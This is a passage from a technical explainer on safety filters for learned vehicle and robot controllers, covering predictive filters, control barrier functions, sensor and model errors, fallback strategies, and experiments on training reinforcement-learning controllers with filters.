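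For the car, the terminal set can be all states in which it is stopped in front of the wall. Suppose the filter plans 2.5 s ahead in steps of 0.1 s. It passes the first request for +2 m/s², as the switching filter did. At the second step the car is 10.99 m away at 10.2 m/s, and no valid plan begins with +2 m/s². The filter instead applies about −2.1 m/s², the closest command to the request that still allows the car to stop before the wall, whereas the switching filter brakes at −5 m/s².

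This gentler braking lasts only one step. The car is then 9.98 m from the wall and needs 9.98 m to stop, so the filter must brake fully until the car comes to rest just touching the wall. The switching filter stopped it 0.59 m short. The car loses all of its spare distance so that the learned controller can have slightly more influence for a tenth of a second. A discrete-time barrier with β = 0 would also allow −2.1, because it too lets the car use its whole margin in one step. In practice, engineers would add a buffer in front of the wall.

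Sometimes the filter finds no full-length plan. With an exact model, the vehicle is then where the last plan predicted, and the rest of that plan still leads to safety. Wabersich and Zeilinger's algorithm shortens the horizon by one step each time the full search fails, so the rest of the old plan remains a solution. If the horizon reaches zero, the vehicle is in the terminal set and the terminal controller takes over. When the filter finds a full-length plan again, it resumes normal operation. A filter could also follow the rest of the old plan if its solver ran out of time.

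The search can fail because Wabersich and Zeilinger require the terminal controller to obey the safety rules but not to keep the vehicle in the terminal set. Extending an old plan by one step may therefore take the vehicle outside that set. If the terminal set is control invariant, there is always a next step that stays inside it, so if a plan exists at the start, one exists at every later step.

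A safety filter can plan over a much shorter horizon than comfortable, foresighted driving requires, because it only needs to look far enough ahead to brake the car to a low speed (Wabersich, Hewing and colleagues, 2019, *Probabilistic model predictive safety certification for learning-based control*).

If the model contains errors, the vehicle drifts away from the plan. To allow for this, Wabersich and Zeilinger tighten the limits further at each step of the plan. In their pendulum simulation, the limits at the end of a 20-step plan are about 38 percent tighter than the real ones. This margin lets the filter correct some drift without exceeding the real limits, but it also makes the filter reject plans that would have been safe.

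### Comparing the families

Hess and colleagues simulated three filters on the same collision problem. A vehicle starts 8 m from an obstacle at 6 m/s and can brake at 5 m/s². Its controller never brakes, like a network that has failed to react to the obstacle.

- The switching filter waits until the vehicle is 3.6 m away, its full stopping distance, and then brakes at 5 m/s².
- The CBF filter, with γ = 2 per second, starts braking at 6.6 m, half a second earlier. Its braking builds up smoothly to about 4 m/s².
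- The predictive filter behaves much like the switching filter. Its terminal set contains only states in which the vehicle has stopped or is moving away, so engineers don't have to work out the full safe set.

The predictive filter plans 30 steps of 0.05 s each, or 1.5 s ahead. Full braking can slow the car by at most 7.5 m/s in that time, so the car in the running example, at 10 m/s, would start outside the filter's safe set.

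The CBF filter is the smoothest of the three here, but it also starts limiting commands earliest. Here, both it and the switching filter use the largest possible safe set, but Wabersich and colleagues used smaller sets for some of the filters they compared on a balanced rod. In that comparison, the CBF filter's set covered about 19 percent of the constraint set, little more than the 17 percent for the simple switching filter, while the largest possible safe set covered roughly half. The CBF filter stopped the chattering, and its torque jumped only when the requested torque did.

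The predictive filter started from a terminal set covering about 23 percent of the constraint set. With a horizon of 20 steps, or one second, its safe set grew larger than the one from Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, which included a buffer for numerical error. Wabersich and colleagues added up how far each filter's torque differed from the requested torque over the run. The total was smallest for the 20-step predictive filter and largest for a two-step version. The longer horizon therefore left the requesting controller with more authority but required several orders of magnitude more computing during operation.

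An ideal filter, calculated with every future request known in advance, overrode the controller for about the first 1.8 seconds and then passed every request unchanged. Its total departure from the controller's requests was far smaller than that of any practical filter, and the differences among the practical filters were small by comparison. In this test, not knowing the controller's future requests mattered more than the choice of filter family.

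| Filter | How it intrudes | Computing during operation | What the model must predict | What engineers must prove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switching, with a stored set | Late if the set is large; replaces the whole command | Very little | The next state | The backup keeps the vehicle in the set |
| Hamilton-Jacobi | As late as safety allows; usually replaces the whole command | Little, after a large calculation in advance | All possible motion, under the worst disturbance | Numerical errors do not exceed the buffer |
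| CBF | Early and gradual, depending on γ | A small quadratic program | How each command changes the margin now | Every state in the set has an allowed command |
| Predictive | Late if the horizon is long; can correct part of a command | A full planning problem at every step | Motion over the whole horizon | The terminal set is safe, and a plan or stored command is always ready in time |

*A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) points out that CBFs and reachability need little computation to run once engineers have a valid function. Finding a valid CBF can be difficult even for simple vehicles. For example, the car's distance from the wall, h = d, is not a valid CBF on its own. Its rate of change is −v, which the command cannot alter at that instant, so no command satisfies the condition when the car approaches too fast. The barrier must also include speed and the car's actual braking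 capacity. If an engineer assumed 8 m/s² of braking for a car capable of only 5, the filter would eventually require braking that the car could not deliver.

Such failures also occur in simulations of published methods. *Predicted-Flow Control Barrier Functions for Real-Time Safe Optimal Control* (2026) compares four methods over 100 trials. One that used a CBF had eight safety violations because its quadratic program had no solution. The other three had none during the motion, but only the paper's own method also kept every predicted path safe.

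Engineers who already have a control invariant set can avoid some of this work. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025) builds a barrier directly from such a set and retains the tuning constant. Predictive filters and CBFs can also be combined. Wabersich and colleagues describe a four-legged robot with a slower predictive filter above a fast CBF filter, both enforcing the same limits on where the feet may land.

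### Learned barrier functions

Engineers who cannot derive a barrier by hand can try to find one by computer. Sum-of-squares programming searches for a polynomial barrier and proves it valid, but Hess and colleagues note that it typically requires the equations of motion to be polynomial too. A neural network can represent a much wider range of barriers. Engineers usually sample many states and train the network to output negative values in forbidden states and positive values in states that should count as safe. They also penalise the network wherever no available command satisfies the CBF condition.

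Training reduces these errors on the sampled states, but the invariance proof requires the condition to hold at every state in the set. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) warns that a learned certificate is not guaranteed to have its required properties. A certificate is a function, such as a barrier, whose existence proves that a system is safe or stable.

A small error can cause a crash. Suppose a network's estimate of the car's margin is always 0.3 m too high. A learned controller that keeps accelerating could then leave the car with nearly 0.3 m less than it needs to stop, and the car could hit the wall at up to about 1.7 m/s. If the estimate were 0.3 m too low, the car would only brake too early, which would reduce the learned controller's authority.

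To restore the proof, engineers must verify the trained network. One method uses a solver to search for a state where the network's output is positive but no available command satisfies the condition. If the solver finds one, engineers add it to the training data and train again. If the solver proves that none exists, the barrier is valid for that model of the vehicle. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) notes that most verification methods assume full knowledge of the system and rely heavily on solvers that scale poorly to deep networks. A barrier network can be smaller than the controller it supervises, which makes it easier to verify but limits the shapes it can represent.

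Another approach is to learn the limit on commands directly. In *Safety Filters for Black-Box Dynamical Systems by Learning Discriminating Hyperplanes*, Lavanakul, Choi and colleagues (2024) train a network to output, for each state, the flat boundary between allowed and forbidden commands. The CBF condition is a special case of such a boundary. In one version, they start with a set already known to be control invariant. They hold each sampled command for a short look-ahead time and label it unsafe if the system ends up outside the set. The look-ahead time works somewhat like γ. A longer look-ahead makes the filter act earlier, but can also leave no allowed command.

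He and colleagues learn a function that scores a state and a command together. A standard CBF filter needs a model during operation to predict how a command will change the margin. If engineers learn both the model and the barrier from data, the errors in the two compound. With the combined score, the filter doesn't need a model during operation. To allow for mistakes in the score, He and colleagues tighten the safety limits before training and prove that the resulting controller still obeys the original ones. The proof depends on a bound on the learning error, so engineers still have to show that the network stays within it.

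Engineers who cannot verify a learned barrier can test it on random states. If thirty million independent samples contain no violation, they can conclude with 95 percent confidence that fewer than one state in ten million violates the condition. A computer can run that test far faster than a car can drive thirty million hours. But the test only limits the share of states that violate the condition, and a learned controller does not visit states at random. If a gap in the barrier lies on the quickest route, reinforcement learning can lead the vehicle through it repeatedly.

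## What the proofs assume, and what happens when no safe command is left

The invariance theorem holds for any learned controller, but only under six assumptions. The filter must have the correct state of the vehicle, disturbances must stay within their limits, the model must be accurate, the actuators must be as strong as modeled, the computer must finish in time, and the list of failure states must be complete. If all six held, a filter could eliminate the chance that a critical event gets out of control. Hess and colleagues conclude that in real systems it can only lower that chance.

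### A wrong state estimate

Suppose the car's distance sensor always reads 1 m too long. As before, the car starts 12 m from the wall at 10 m/s, and its learned controller keeps requesting +2 m/s². With a correct sensor, the switching filter rejected the second command. Now it predicts that this command will leave 10.96 m to the wall, more than the 10.82 m the car will need to stop, so it passes the command. The true distance left is 9.96 m. The filter rejects the third command and brakes fully, but the car hits the wall at about 2.9 m/s.

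An error of 0.8 m would have done no harm in this run, because the filter would still have rejected the second command. A test from this starting point could therefore miss a badly calibrated sensor.

The simplest repair is to subtract the largest possible error from every distance reading. Errors in speed are harder to cover with a fixed buffer because their effect on stopping distance grows with speed. If the true speed is 0.2 m/s above a reading of 10 m/s, the car needs 0.4 m more to stop than the filter calculates. With the same error at a reading of 30 m/s, the shortfall is 1.2 m.

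*Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2020) builds the buffer into the barrier condition. Let x̂ be the estimated state, and let ε be the largest distance there could be between x̂ and the true state, given the present measurement. The filter then requires

ḣ(x̂, u) ≥ −γh(x̂) + a + b‖u‖

where a and b are both proportional to ε. The term a covers how much γh, and the part of ḣ that doesn't depend on the command, could differ between the estimated state and the true one. The term b‖u‖ covers the effect of the command, which a wrong estimate misjudges more when the command is large. With no measurement error, a and b are zero and the ordinary condition returns. If the filter can always find a command that satisfies the stricter condition, the true state stays in the safe set. The optimisation problem also stays convex, meaning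 that it has no false minima for a solver to get stuck in.

For the car, suppose the speed is exact and the distance may be wrong by up to 1 m. The buffer then has the same effect as reducing the spare distance by 1 m. At a measured distance of 12 m and a speed of 10 m/s, with γ = 5 per second, the ordinary filter lets the car coast, while the robust filter brakes at 2.5 m/s² even if the measured distance is correct.

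*Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Cosner, Singletary and colleagues, 2021) combines this condition with a simulated backup controller. In one simulation, a Segway drove towards a line it was not allowed to cross while its position estimate lagged 0.4 m behind its true position. The Segway left the safe set after 3 seconds with the ordinary filter but stayed inside with the robust filter. The researchers had chosen the error themselves, so they could easily supply a valid bound. They also ran the method on a real Segway that estimated its position with a stereo camera.

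Finding such a bound for a learned perception system is much harder. The 2020 paper explores deriving it from the density of the training data, so that the bound grows where examples are sparse. *ATOM-CBF* (2025) says that measurement-robust barriers cover static, bounded errors, and proposes an adaptive method for measurements unlike the training data. A buffer around each detected boat also doesn't protect against a boat that the network fails to detect.

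### Disturbances, models and weak brakes

A robust barrier requires the condition on ḣ to hold for every permitted disturbance. Hobbs and colleagues show that the filter often needs to check only the extreme combinations of disturbances. If wind and current can each push a ferry with any force between two limits, there are four such combinations.

On the wet road from the earlier example, which may reduce the car's braking by 1 m/s², a robust barrier is d − v²/8. At 30 m/s this adds 22.5 m to the required distance, and the car must keep this extra distance on dry days too. Ice that leaves only 2 m/s² of braking exceeds the assumed limit, so the proof would not apply, and the car would need 25 m to stop from 10 m/s. Hess and colleagues say engineers can either exclude disturbances beyond the limit from the operational design domain or show that they are rare enough. If engineers exclude ice,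 something must detect it before the car drives onto it.

Errors in the vehicle model can invalidate the guarantee in the same way. Hobbs and colleagues warn that a more detailed model can take a great deal of work and still predict less accurately than a simple one. They suggest adding a disturbance large enough to cover the difference between the model and the vehicle. A filter that simulates its backup controller must then check every path the vehicle might take, not just one. For many systems, a single simulation with twice as many variables can compute a box that contains all the possible states. The box usually includes states that the vehicle could never reach, so the filter also rejects some safe commands.

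Suppose the car's sensor is now correct but its hot brakes deliver 4 m/s² instead of 5. The filter starts braking 10.99 m from the wall, at 10.2 m/s, as it originally did. The car needs 13 m to stop, so it hits the wall at about 4 m/s, faster than with the faulty sensor. A monitor could compare the deceleration the filter commands with the deceleration the car achieves, and then shrink the safe set. But the weakness shows only when the car brakes, which may be too late if it hasn't braked hard since the fault began.

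### Late commands and missing hazards

A slow computer can cause the same crash as the faulty sensor. If the filter takes 0.1 s too long to compute the second command, and the first command stays in force meanwhile, the car accelerates for one more interval and hits the wall at 2.9 m/s. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, describe the general problem that a robot and its surroundings keep changing during sensing and computation, so a good target can be out of date before the robot acts on it.

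Predictive filters are especially at risk of missing deadlines, because they solve a full planning problem at every step. For vehicles with nonlinear dynamics, Hess and colleagues list worst-case computing time and solver reliability as open challenges. Besides storing a safe command for missed deadlines, engineers can make the filter predict the vehicle's state at the moment the command takes effect. At 10 m/s, allowing for a delay of 0.1 s requires about a metre of extra distance. Engineers may also prefer a simpler filter, since limits on size, weight and power often rule out a fast onboard computer.

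If a hazard is missing from the list, the filter passes commands that lead to it and gives no warning. Hess and colleagues stress that a filter enforces the rules engineers give it, and that engineers must still identify hazards and define the operational design domain. An unlisted hazard can also make the filter's own intervention dangerous. For example, a ferry's filter might reverse the engine to avoid a drifting barge while passengers are still crossing the gangway.

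Hobbs and colleagues use the term "innocuity" for the property that the chosen action has no unacceptable effect on the larger system. An interlock monitor can help by blocking a recovery manoeuvre when it would do damage, such as when a robot is attached to another machine. Engineers must still anticipate those conditions, and each rule they add leaves the filter fewer commands to choose from.

### When no command satisfies the rules

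A filter's optimisation problem is infeasible when no available command meets all its conditions. This can happen even if the vehicle is safe. Suppose a car could stop with 0.5 m to spare and its sensor reading is correct, but its filter subtracts 1 m in case the sensor is wrong. The calculated margin is −0.5 m, so the barrier condition requires the margin to grow. Full braking only keeps it constant, so no command satisfies the condition, even though the car could still stop in time.

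Even when the solver finds no answer, the software must send a command to the brakes. If it left the last command in force, the car might accelerate into the wall. Hobbs and colleagues therefore recommend a backup controller for such cases, and full braking works as the backup for this car.

Full braking is also the best choice if a collision is unavoidable. For a car travelling at 10 m/s, 9 m from an obstacle, it reduces the impact speed to 3.2 m/s and removes nine-tenths of the car's kinetic energy. A filter that only reported "no safe command" would lose that benefit.

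Two rules can also conflict even when each is reasonable by itself. Suppose the car is 11 m from the wall at 10 m/s, with a truck close behind. With γ = 5, the wall barrier requires braking of at least 2.5 m/s², but the truck will hit the car if it brakes harder than 2 m/s². Raising γ to 7 lowers the required braking to 1.5 m/s², but this resolves the conflict only briefly. If the car then brakes at 2 m/s², the wall barrier requires more than 3.5 m/s² after 0.1 s. A filter designed for both rules together would have treated 2 m/s² as the car's maximum braking and started slowing the car 25 m from the wall.

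If one rule matters less, engineers can make it soft. They add a non-negative slack variable δ to its condition and penalise δ heavily:

minimise ½‖u − u_req‖² + pδ², subject to ḣ₁ ≥ −γh₁ and ḣ₂ ≥ −γh₂ − δ

With a large p, the filter breaks the soft rule only when it must, and by as little as possible. This works for a lane marking, but for the wall and the truck, someone would have to decide in advance which collision is worse.

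Separate recovery systems can conflict too. Hobbs and colleagues describe an aircraft that is about to hit the ground and cross its geofence, the boundary of its permitted area. One modular design deals with the most critical threat first, so the aircraft may climb clear of the ground but cross the geofence. An integrated system could look for a manoeuvre that avoids both, but it takes longer to develop and costs more. The modular parts are easier to verify individually, but the design then relies more on the software that chooses between them.

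### Chattering and deadlock

Sensor noise makes chattering more likely, because readings can move back and forth across the edge of the safe set even when the vehicle is moving steadily. Chattering can interrupt other equipment and make passengers uncomfortable. One remedy is hysteresis, in which the filter returns control to the learned controller at a larger margin than the one at which it took over. Another is to blend the learned controller's command gradually into the backup's as the vehicle nears the edge.

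Hysteresis can leave the car stuck. Suppose the filter returns control only when the car has at least 1 m to spare. Full braking keeps the car's spare distance at 0.59 m until it stops, so the filter never returns control unless another rule lets the car reverse.

A vehicle that obeys every safety rule but can no longer make progress is in deadlock. A filter that changes commands as little as possible can cause this. Suppose a robot can move in any direction, and an obstacle is directly between it and its goal. Its learned controller requests 1 m/s straight ahead. At the edge of the safe set, the filter allows no forward speed. Standing still differs from the request by 1 m/s, while moving sideways at 1 m/s differs by about 1.4 m/s, so the filter stops the robot at every step.

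Large buffers can block a route that is physically open. In *Confidence-Adaptive Lipschitz-Managed Control Barrier Functions for Risk-Aware Control*, van Dolderen (2025) simulated a square robot, 1 m wide and about 1.41 m across the diagonal, in a series of narrowing gaps and in a cluttered space. With a standard measurement-robust filter, the robot got stuck in both. The filter needed about 1 m of clearance beyond the robot's diagonal.

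An adaptive filter needed only 0.34 m, and the robot reached its goal in both environments without a collision. The filter used a smaller error bound where the robot had good position measurements, and it calculated how sharply the barrier changed near the robot instead of using the worst value anywhere on the map. But when progress stalled in a tight space, it ignored some of the steepest changes and lowered the speed limit. The strict guarantee requires the filter to include all of those changes, so the robot got through partly by taking more risk. When van Dolderen raised the maximum standard deviation of the position noise from 0.10 m to 0.15 m, the adaptive filter deadlocked too. These results come from a master's thesis with three runs per filter in each environment, but they show how easily a margin for sensor error can close a usable route.

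### What to try when correction fails

Designers need to decide what the vehicle should do if a small correction is not enough. The responses below are in one possible order, from least to most disruptive.

| Response | On the ferry | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the command | The filter adds some rudder to clear a barge | A good state estimate and an allowed command |
| Run a recovery manoeuvre | The ferry turns hard away, then the network resumes | Enough room and time, and a rule for returning control |
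| Revert to a simpler controller | A conventional autopilot finishes the crossing | A controller verified for the rest of the trip |
| Reach a minimal risk condition | The ferry leaves the channel and holds position | A safe place within reach, and enough power to get there and stay |
| Hand over to a person | The master takes the helm | Someone present who understands the situation and has time to act |

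Correction also depends on which commands the filter can change. For instance, a filter that can alter only a spacecraft's waypoints cannot directly limit the torque that another controller uses to reach them.

A recovery guardrail prevents one specific kind of accident and then returns control. Designers often choose a few manoeuvres in advance because these are easier to verify and quicker to compute than a new plan. According to Hobbs and colleagues, when several manoeuvres would work, a popular approach is to wait until only one still would and then use it. This keeps interventions rare, but if that manoeuvre fails, there may be no alternative.

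A reversionary guardrail switches to another controller that can finish the mission. That controller must handle the whole remaining journey, including the harbour entrance and the berth, so it is harder to build than a recovery manoeuvre. It may also be slower or use more fuel. The guardrail doesn't need to wait for an imminent collision, so it can switch as soon as the learned controller's behaviour becomes unacceptable.

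Early warning would make that switch easier. *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of a "watchdog" that uses activity inside a neural network to predict how well the network will perform. In flight data from a small satellite, the predicted performance began to fall at about 900 seconds, nearly six minutes before the satellite stopped meeting its pointing requirement at about 1,250 seconds. This was a single event, and the network was turning the satellite away from its target to keep the Sun out of its sensor's view. A simpler controller under the same safety rule would have had to turn away too.

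A fixed-wing aircraft cannot reach a minimal risk condition by stopping in the air, because its wings need sufficient forward speed to keep it aloft. It can circle instead, but at 50 m/s with its wings banked at 30 degrees, the circle is almost 900 m across. A gust can push the aircraft off that path, so its controller must be able to bring it back. Circling also uses fuel, so the aircraft must eventually land on a runway or elsewhere. A safety proof that ends with the aircraft circling must either assume unlimited fuel or include the landing.

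A person can help only if the vehicle stays safe until they are ready to act. If taking over requires ten seconds, a car at 10 m/s travels 100 m before the person has control. This is a reason to reach a minimal risk condition before handing over control, unless the person is already paying attention.

The car will sometimes have to skip fallback steps. If its only distance sensor fails, the filter cannot calculate a correction or decide when a recovery manoeuvre is necessary. The car can still brake to a stop, because braking doesn't require a distance measurement, but it may hit something if it was already too close.

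### Faults that disable both the controller and the filter

A filter adds little protection against a fault that also disables it. In the earlier example, the ferry's network and filter together allowed one uncontrolled event in a billion hours. If both use the same radar, and once in 100,000 hours it fails in a way that makes both of them err, the total rate becomes about ten thousand times higher, almost all of it due to the radar. Improving the network or the filter's software would barely lower that rate.

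Engineers call this common-cause failure. To look for it, they need to trace everything that the filter and the learned controller share:

- **Sensors.** Giving the filter its own distance sensor protects it if the other one breaks. Two identical cameras can still fail together in fog.
- **Power.** A shared power failure could stop both computers. A truck with brakes that engage when power is lost would come to a stop, but a drone would fall.
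- **Computers.** A neural network that overloads a shared processor can delay the filter. The filter needs its own processor or guaranteed computing time.
- **Actuators.** A separate backup controller still has to use the ferry's only rudder.

Software checks can catch some of these faults. Hobbs and colleagues list "heartbeat" signals, which show that a component is still running, and checks that incoming data lie within a reasonable range. A failure monitor can also stop the filter from acting on bad data. Without one, a faulty navigation system might cause an aircraft to roll upside down and pull towards the ground during a manoeuvre meant to avoid it.

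Turning off the filter prevents that accident but removes the protection just when a sensor has failed. On a crewed aircraft, the pilot can continue flying. An uncrewed vehicle needs another response, such as a backup controller that doesn't depend on the failed sensor.

None of these software checks would catch the car's 1 m error. A reading of 13 m is plausible, and it falls at the same rate as the true distance, so comparing it with the car's speed would not reveal the error. With a second, independent distance sensor, the filter could detect the disagreement but not determine which reading is right. It could use the shorter reading, but it would then brake unnecessarily whenever either sensor reads too short. With three sensors, it could use the middle reading, which remains correct if only one sensor is wrong.

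Running the network and the filter on separate hardware doesn't help if both rely on the same wrong assumption. If engineers train the network in a simulator that assumes 5 m/s² of braking and use the same figure in the filter, both can fail at once on a car with weaker brakes. Independently measuring the car's actual braking would help more here than adding another computer.

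## Experiments with learned controllers under a filter

When the sensors, brakes and computers all work, researchers can measure a filter's effect by running the same learned controller with the filter on and off and counting collisions. Collision counts alone can mislead, because a vehicle can avoid collisions by not moving. In a good trial, researchers therefore also report how often the vehicle finished its task and the override rate, the share of decisions in which the filter changed the controller's command.

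If the override rate is very high, the trial mostly measures the backup controller. This happened in a pendulum experiment in *Learning When to Act* (2026). The full method trains a network to choose both a command and how long to hold it. When the holding time was fixed and the network chose only the command, the filter overrode it on 80.6 percent of steps, and the resulting system differed little from a conventional controller.

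### Collisions with the filter on and off

*Modular Control Architecture for Safe Marine Navigation* (2023) put a predictive safety filter around a simulated ship's controller, which was trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. The filtered ship avoided collisions and finished its route significantly more often than the unfiltered one. It still collided three times in 300 simulations of real-world scenarios, although in theory the filter prevents every collision when its assumptions hold. In one simulated area, the filter's safety margins sometimes kept the ship from moving forward even though there was a passable route.

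A similar filter in *Digital Twin of Autonomous Surface Vessels for Safe Maritime Navigation* (2024) also requires the last position in each plan to be a safe distance from every obstacle. This requirement serves as the terminal safe set.

In *Designing Control Barrier Function via Probabilistic Enumeration for Safe Reinforcement Learning Navigation*, Marzari, Trotti and colleagues (2025) built a barrier filter around the weaknesses of a particular network. They recorded the situations in which the network made unsafe choices during training, then searched similar situations for others where it would probably do the same. The search is probabilistic, so it isn't guaranteed to find them all. The filter then steers the robot away from these situations and from any obstacle its sensors detect, changing the network's speed and turning rate as little as possible.

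This barrier depends only on distance, which was not enough for the car approaching a wall. It can work for a small wheeled robot because the filter corrects a commanded speed, which the robot reaches almost immediately. A boat has more momentum, so it takes longer to change speed. A second controller computes the thrust the boat needs to reach the filtered speed, and how well the barrier protects the boat depends on how closely that controller tracks that speed.

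Marzari and colleagues tested the filter in simulation on a wheeled robot among fixed indoor obstacles and on a water-monitoring boat subject to drift and sensor noise. They trained three kinds of controller: one with no information about collisions, one with a small penalty for them, and one that had to keep its expected number of collisions at zero. All three still collided after training. With the filter on, none collided across 100 test trajectories, and all reached their goals more often.

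The higher success rate is surprising because the filter only restricts commands. Marzari and colleagues explain that controllers trained under strict safety penalties often stood still, sometimes in open space, and that the filter's corrections got them moving again. The filter cannot navigate, so this works only if the network can find its way from the new position. They don't report how often the filter overrode the network. With no collisions in 100 trajectories, the true collision rate could still be as high as 3 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

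In *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots*, Zhong, Liu and Wang (2026) measured the separate effects of a filter and a learned predictor. They tested a simulated robot arm on ten manipulation tasks, but a ferry could use the same design. At each step the system proposes 16 short sequences of actions. A neural network predicts the result of each over the next two seconds and ranks them by progress and risk. The filter, a shield with no learned parts, then removes any sequence that fails one of eight checks, including whether the robot would hit something and whether it could still stop afterwards. If none is left, the robot stops, backs up, searches again with more candidates or calls a person, in that order.

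The researchers ran 600 episodes for each configuration.

| Configuration | Task success | Collisions | Stuck | Actions rejected | Fallback used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First proposal, no shield | 54% | 18% | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| First proposal, one-step collision check | 53% | 11% | 14% | 9% | 6% |
| First proposal, full shield | 55% | 4% | 17% | 16% | 11% |
| Learned ranking, no shield | 59% | 9% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
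| Learned ranking, full shield | 62% | 3% | 9% | 14% | 8% |
| Random choice, full shield | 31% | 7% | 22% | 15% | 12% |

Without ranking, the full shield cut the number of episodes with a collision from about 108 to 24, while checking only the next step left 66. With the full shield, the robot finished its tasks about as often as before, but it got stuck in about 30 more episodes. The collision results fit the argument that a filter must look for states from which the vehicle can still recover. However, the full shield also added other checks, so the stopping check may not account for all of the improvement.

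With the full shield in place, adding the learned ranking reduced collisions from 4 to 3 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The ranking mainly helped the robot finish the task. Success rose by seven percentage points, and the robot got stuck about half as often.

In this test, the quality of the learned controller still mattered with the filter on. With the same shield, the random controller had more than twice the collision rate of the ranked one. If the invariance theorem's assumptions had held, neither would have had any collisions. The shield evidently missed some hazards, and the random controller ran into them more often. Zhong and colleagues list several hazards their shield does not cover, such as an obstacle that the depth sensor misses or a person who steps into the robot's path after the check.

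### Training with the filter on

Keeping the filter on during training prevents most crashes, but it can deprive the learning algorithm of information. Suppose the car is at the edge of its safe set and its network outputs an acceleration of 1, 2 or 3 m/s². The filter replaces each of these with full braking, so the car moves the same way every time. The algorithm cannot determine which output was closest to acceptable, or in which direction to adjust the network.

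Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), who include Simplex co-inventor Lui Sha, measured this effect in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*. They used a simulated cart-pole, in which a motor pushes a cart back and forth to keep a hinged pole upright. The backup controller always returned the cart to the centre of its track, but the learned controller had to bring it to one of three targets: the centre, 10 cm from the centre or 20 cm from the centre. With the two off-centre targets, the override rate fell at first but stopped falling after about 20,000 training steps. At about the same time, the algorithm's estimates of future reward became much less accurate, and the learned controller stopped improving.

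Their alternative blends the two commands gradually:

u = (1 − λ) × u_learned + λ × u_backup

The weight λ (lambda) is 0 when the vehicle is well inside its safe set and 1 at the edge. Let m be the safety margin, scaled to run from 1 in clearly safe states to 0 at the edge. Then

λ = (e^(p(1−m)) − 1) / (e^p − 1)

where a larger p makes the backup's influence arrive later and more suddenly. If the car is halfway to the edge, the network requests +2 m/s² and the backup wants −5, a p of 1 gives a command of about −0.6. A p of 5 gives about +1.5. The training algorithm adjusts p along with the network, so the learned component helps to set its own control authority. In the cart-pole tests, p rose when the backup's goal conflicted with the task, which kept more authority with the network. At the edge itself, the backup always has full control, whatever p is.

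Blending changes the command in every state where λ is above zero, so the algorithm can still detect how the network's request affected the result. It also reduces the algorithm's random exploration where a random command is most dangerous. But the average of two safe commands can be unsafe. If a ferry's network steers left to pass a barge and its backup steers right, an equal blend sends the ferry straight at the barge. The ferry is then safe only because the backup takes full control at the edge, as it would with a switching filter.

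The next table gives the average reward and number of safety violations over five training runs of each method.

| Method | Cart-pole: reward | Cart-pole: violations | Quadrotor: reward | Quadrotor: violations | Four-legged robot: reward | Four-legged robot: violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 479 | 74 | 0.6 | 2,437 | 602 | 1,896 |
| Switching filter | 385 | 0 | 18 | 50 | 1,881 | 0.2 |
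| CBF filter | 448 | 44 | 132 | 877 | 13 | 17,502 |
| Blended commands | 478 | 0 | 741 | 0 | 2,015 | 0 |

The blended controller had no violations in any of these tasks, and its advantage was largest on the quadrotor. On the four-legged robot, its reward was only slightly higher than the switching filter's, and this difference means little because rewards varied so much between runs. The switching filter did better than the blended controller on a fourth task, regulating a simulated patient's blood glucose, where neither had a violation.

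The four-legged robot had about nine times as many violations with the CBF filter as with no filter. Cao and colleagues argue that hard interventions work poorly on complex robots because they cause sudden changes that make learning unstable. This instability explains the low reward but not the violations, because a valid barrier would have prevented them however badly the network learned. At least one of the proof's assumptions must have failed in the simulator.

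Comparisons like this also depend on how carefully researchers treat the rival methods. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, tried to reproduce published comparisons in safe reinforcement learning from the original code. They found that some researchers gave only their own method easier starting positions or better-tuned settings. Others made the ordinary method learn to continue after crashes that no real vehicle could recover from. When Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues removed these inconsistencies, almost all the claimed improvements disappeared.

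Hamilton and colleagues then ran a much larger comparison of their own. They trained 880 controllers using two learning algorithms, four types of filter and several ways of telling the algorithm about interventions, repeating the training from ten random starting points. They tested each controller 100 times, with the filter on and off. They conclude that training with a filter "always runs the risk of forming dependence", meaning that the controller behaves well with the filter on but badly with it off.

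In the car example, the network can come to depend on the filter. If the filter always brakes in time during training and interventions don't reduce the reward, the network may never learn to brake, because it can drive at the wall on every run and still earn full reward. The ship researchers avoided this incentive by replacing the penalty for collisions with a penalty for activating the filter. They describe the change as fairly simple. The filter had the most effect early in training. Other researchers increase the penalty with the size of the filter's correction.

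Hamilton and colleagues found that a switching filter with a stored safe set made learning easiest. PPO, which learns from actions chosen by its current controller, gained more from training with a filter than an algorithm that also reuses older experience did. They also found that a well-designed reward was essential, so engineers still have to describe good behaviour when they use a filter.

A controller's dependence on its filter can cause more accidents even if the filter is never turned off. If dependence raises hazardous commands from one every hundred hours to one every hour, and the filter still misses the same fraction of them, there will be a hundred times as many accidents. Testing the controller alone in a simulator would reveal the increase in hazardous commands, but testing it with the filter on might not.

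*Learning When to Act* also tested the method without either its filter or the penalty for activating the filter. On a simulated quadrotor, one measure of distance from the target state rose from 2.33 to 6.99. The average time between control updates, which the method tries to lengthen, fell from 0.281 to 0.222 seconds. Results also got worse on a pendulum and a cart-pole. The researchers credit the filter with both guiding training and protecting the finished system. Because they removed the filter and penalty together, the test cannot show how much each contributed.

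Engineers can also use a filter only during training. In *LEARN*, Chiu, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a controller for very small drones with a reward that normally favours smooth flight and low energy use. Whenever a barrier function would have corrected the network's command, the reward stopped counting those two goals, so the drone could turn sharply to safety without being penalised. After training, the drones flew without a filter, which left the network's commands unchecked. Running a filter on board would have added to the load on their processor, which runs at 168 MHz with 192 kilobytes of memory.

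### People driving under a learned filter

A filter can also correct commands from a person. In *Safety with Agency*, Lidard and colleagues (2025) tested this with 83 people in a realistic car-racing simulator. Each drove a BMW around the Silverstone circuit with one slower car to overtake. Most had ordinary driving experience but had never raced.

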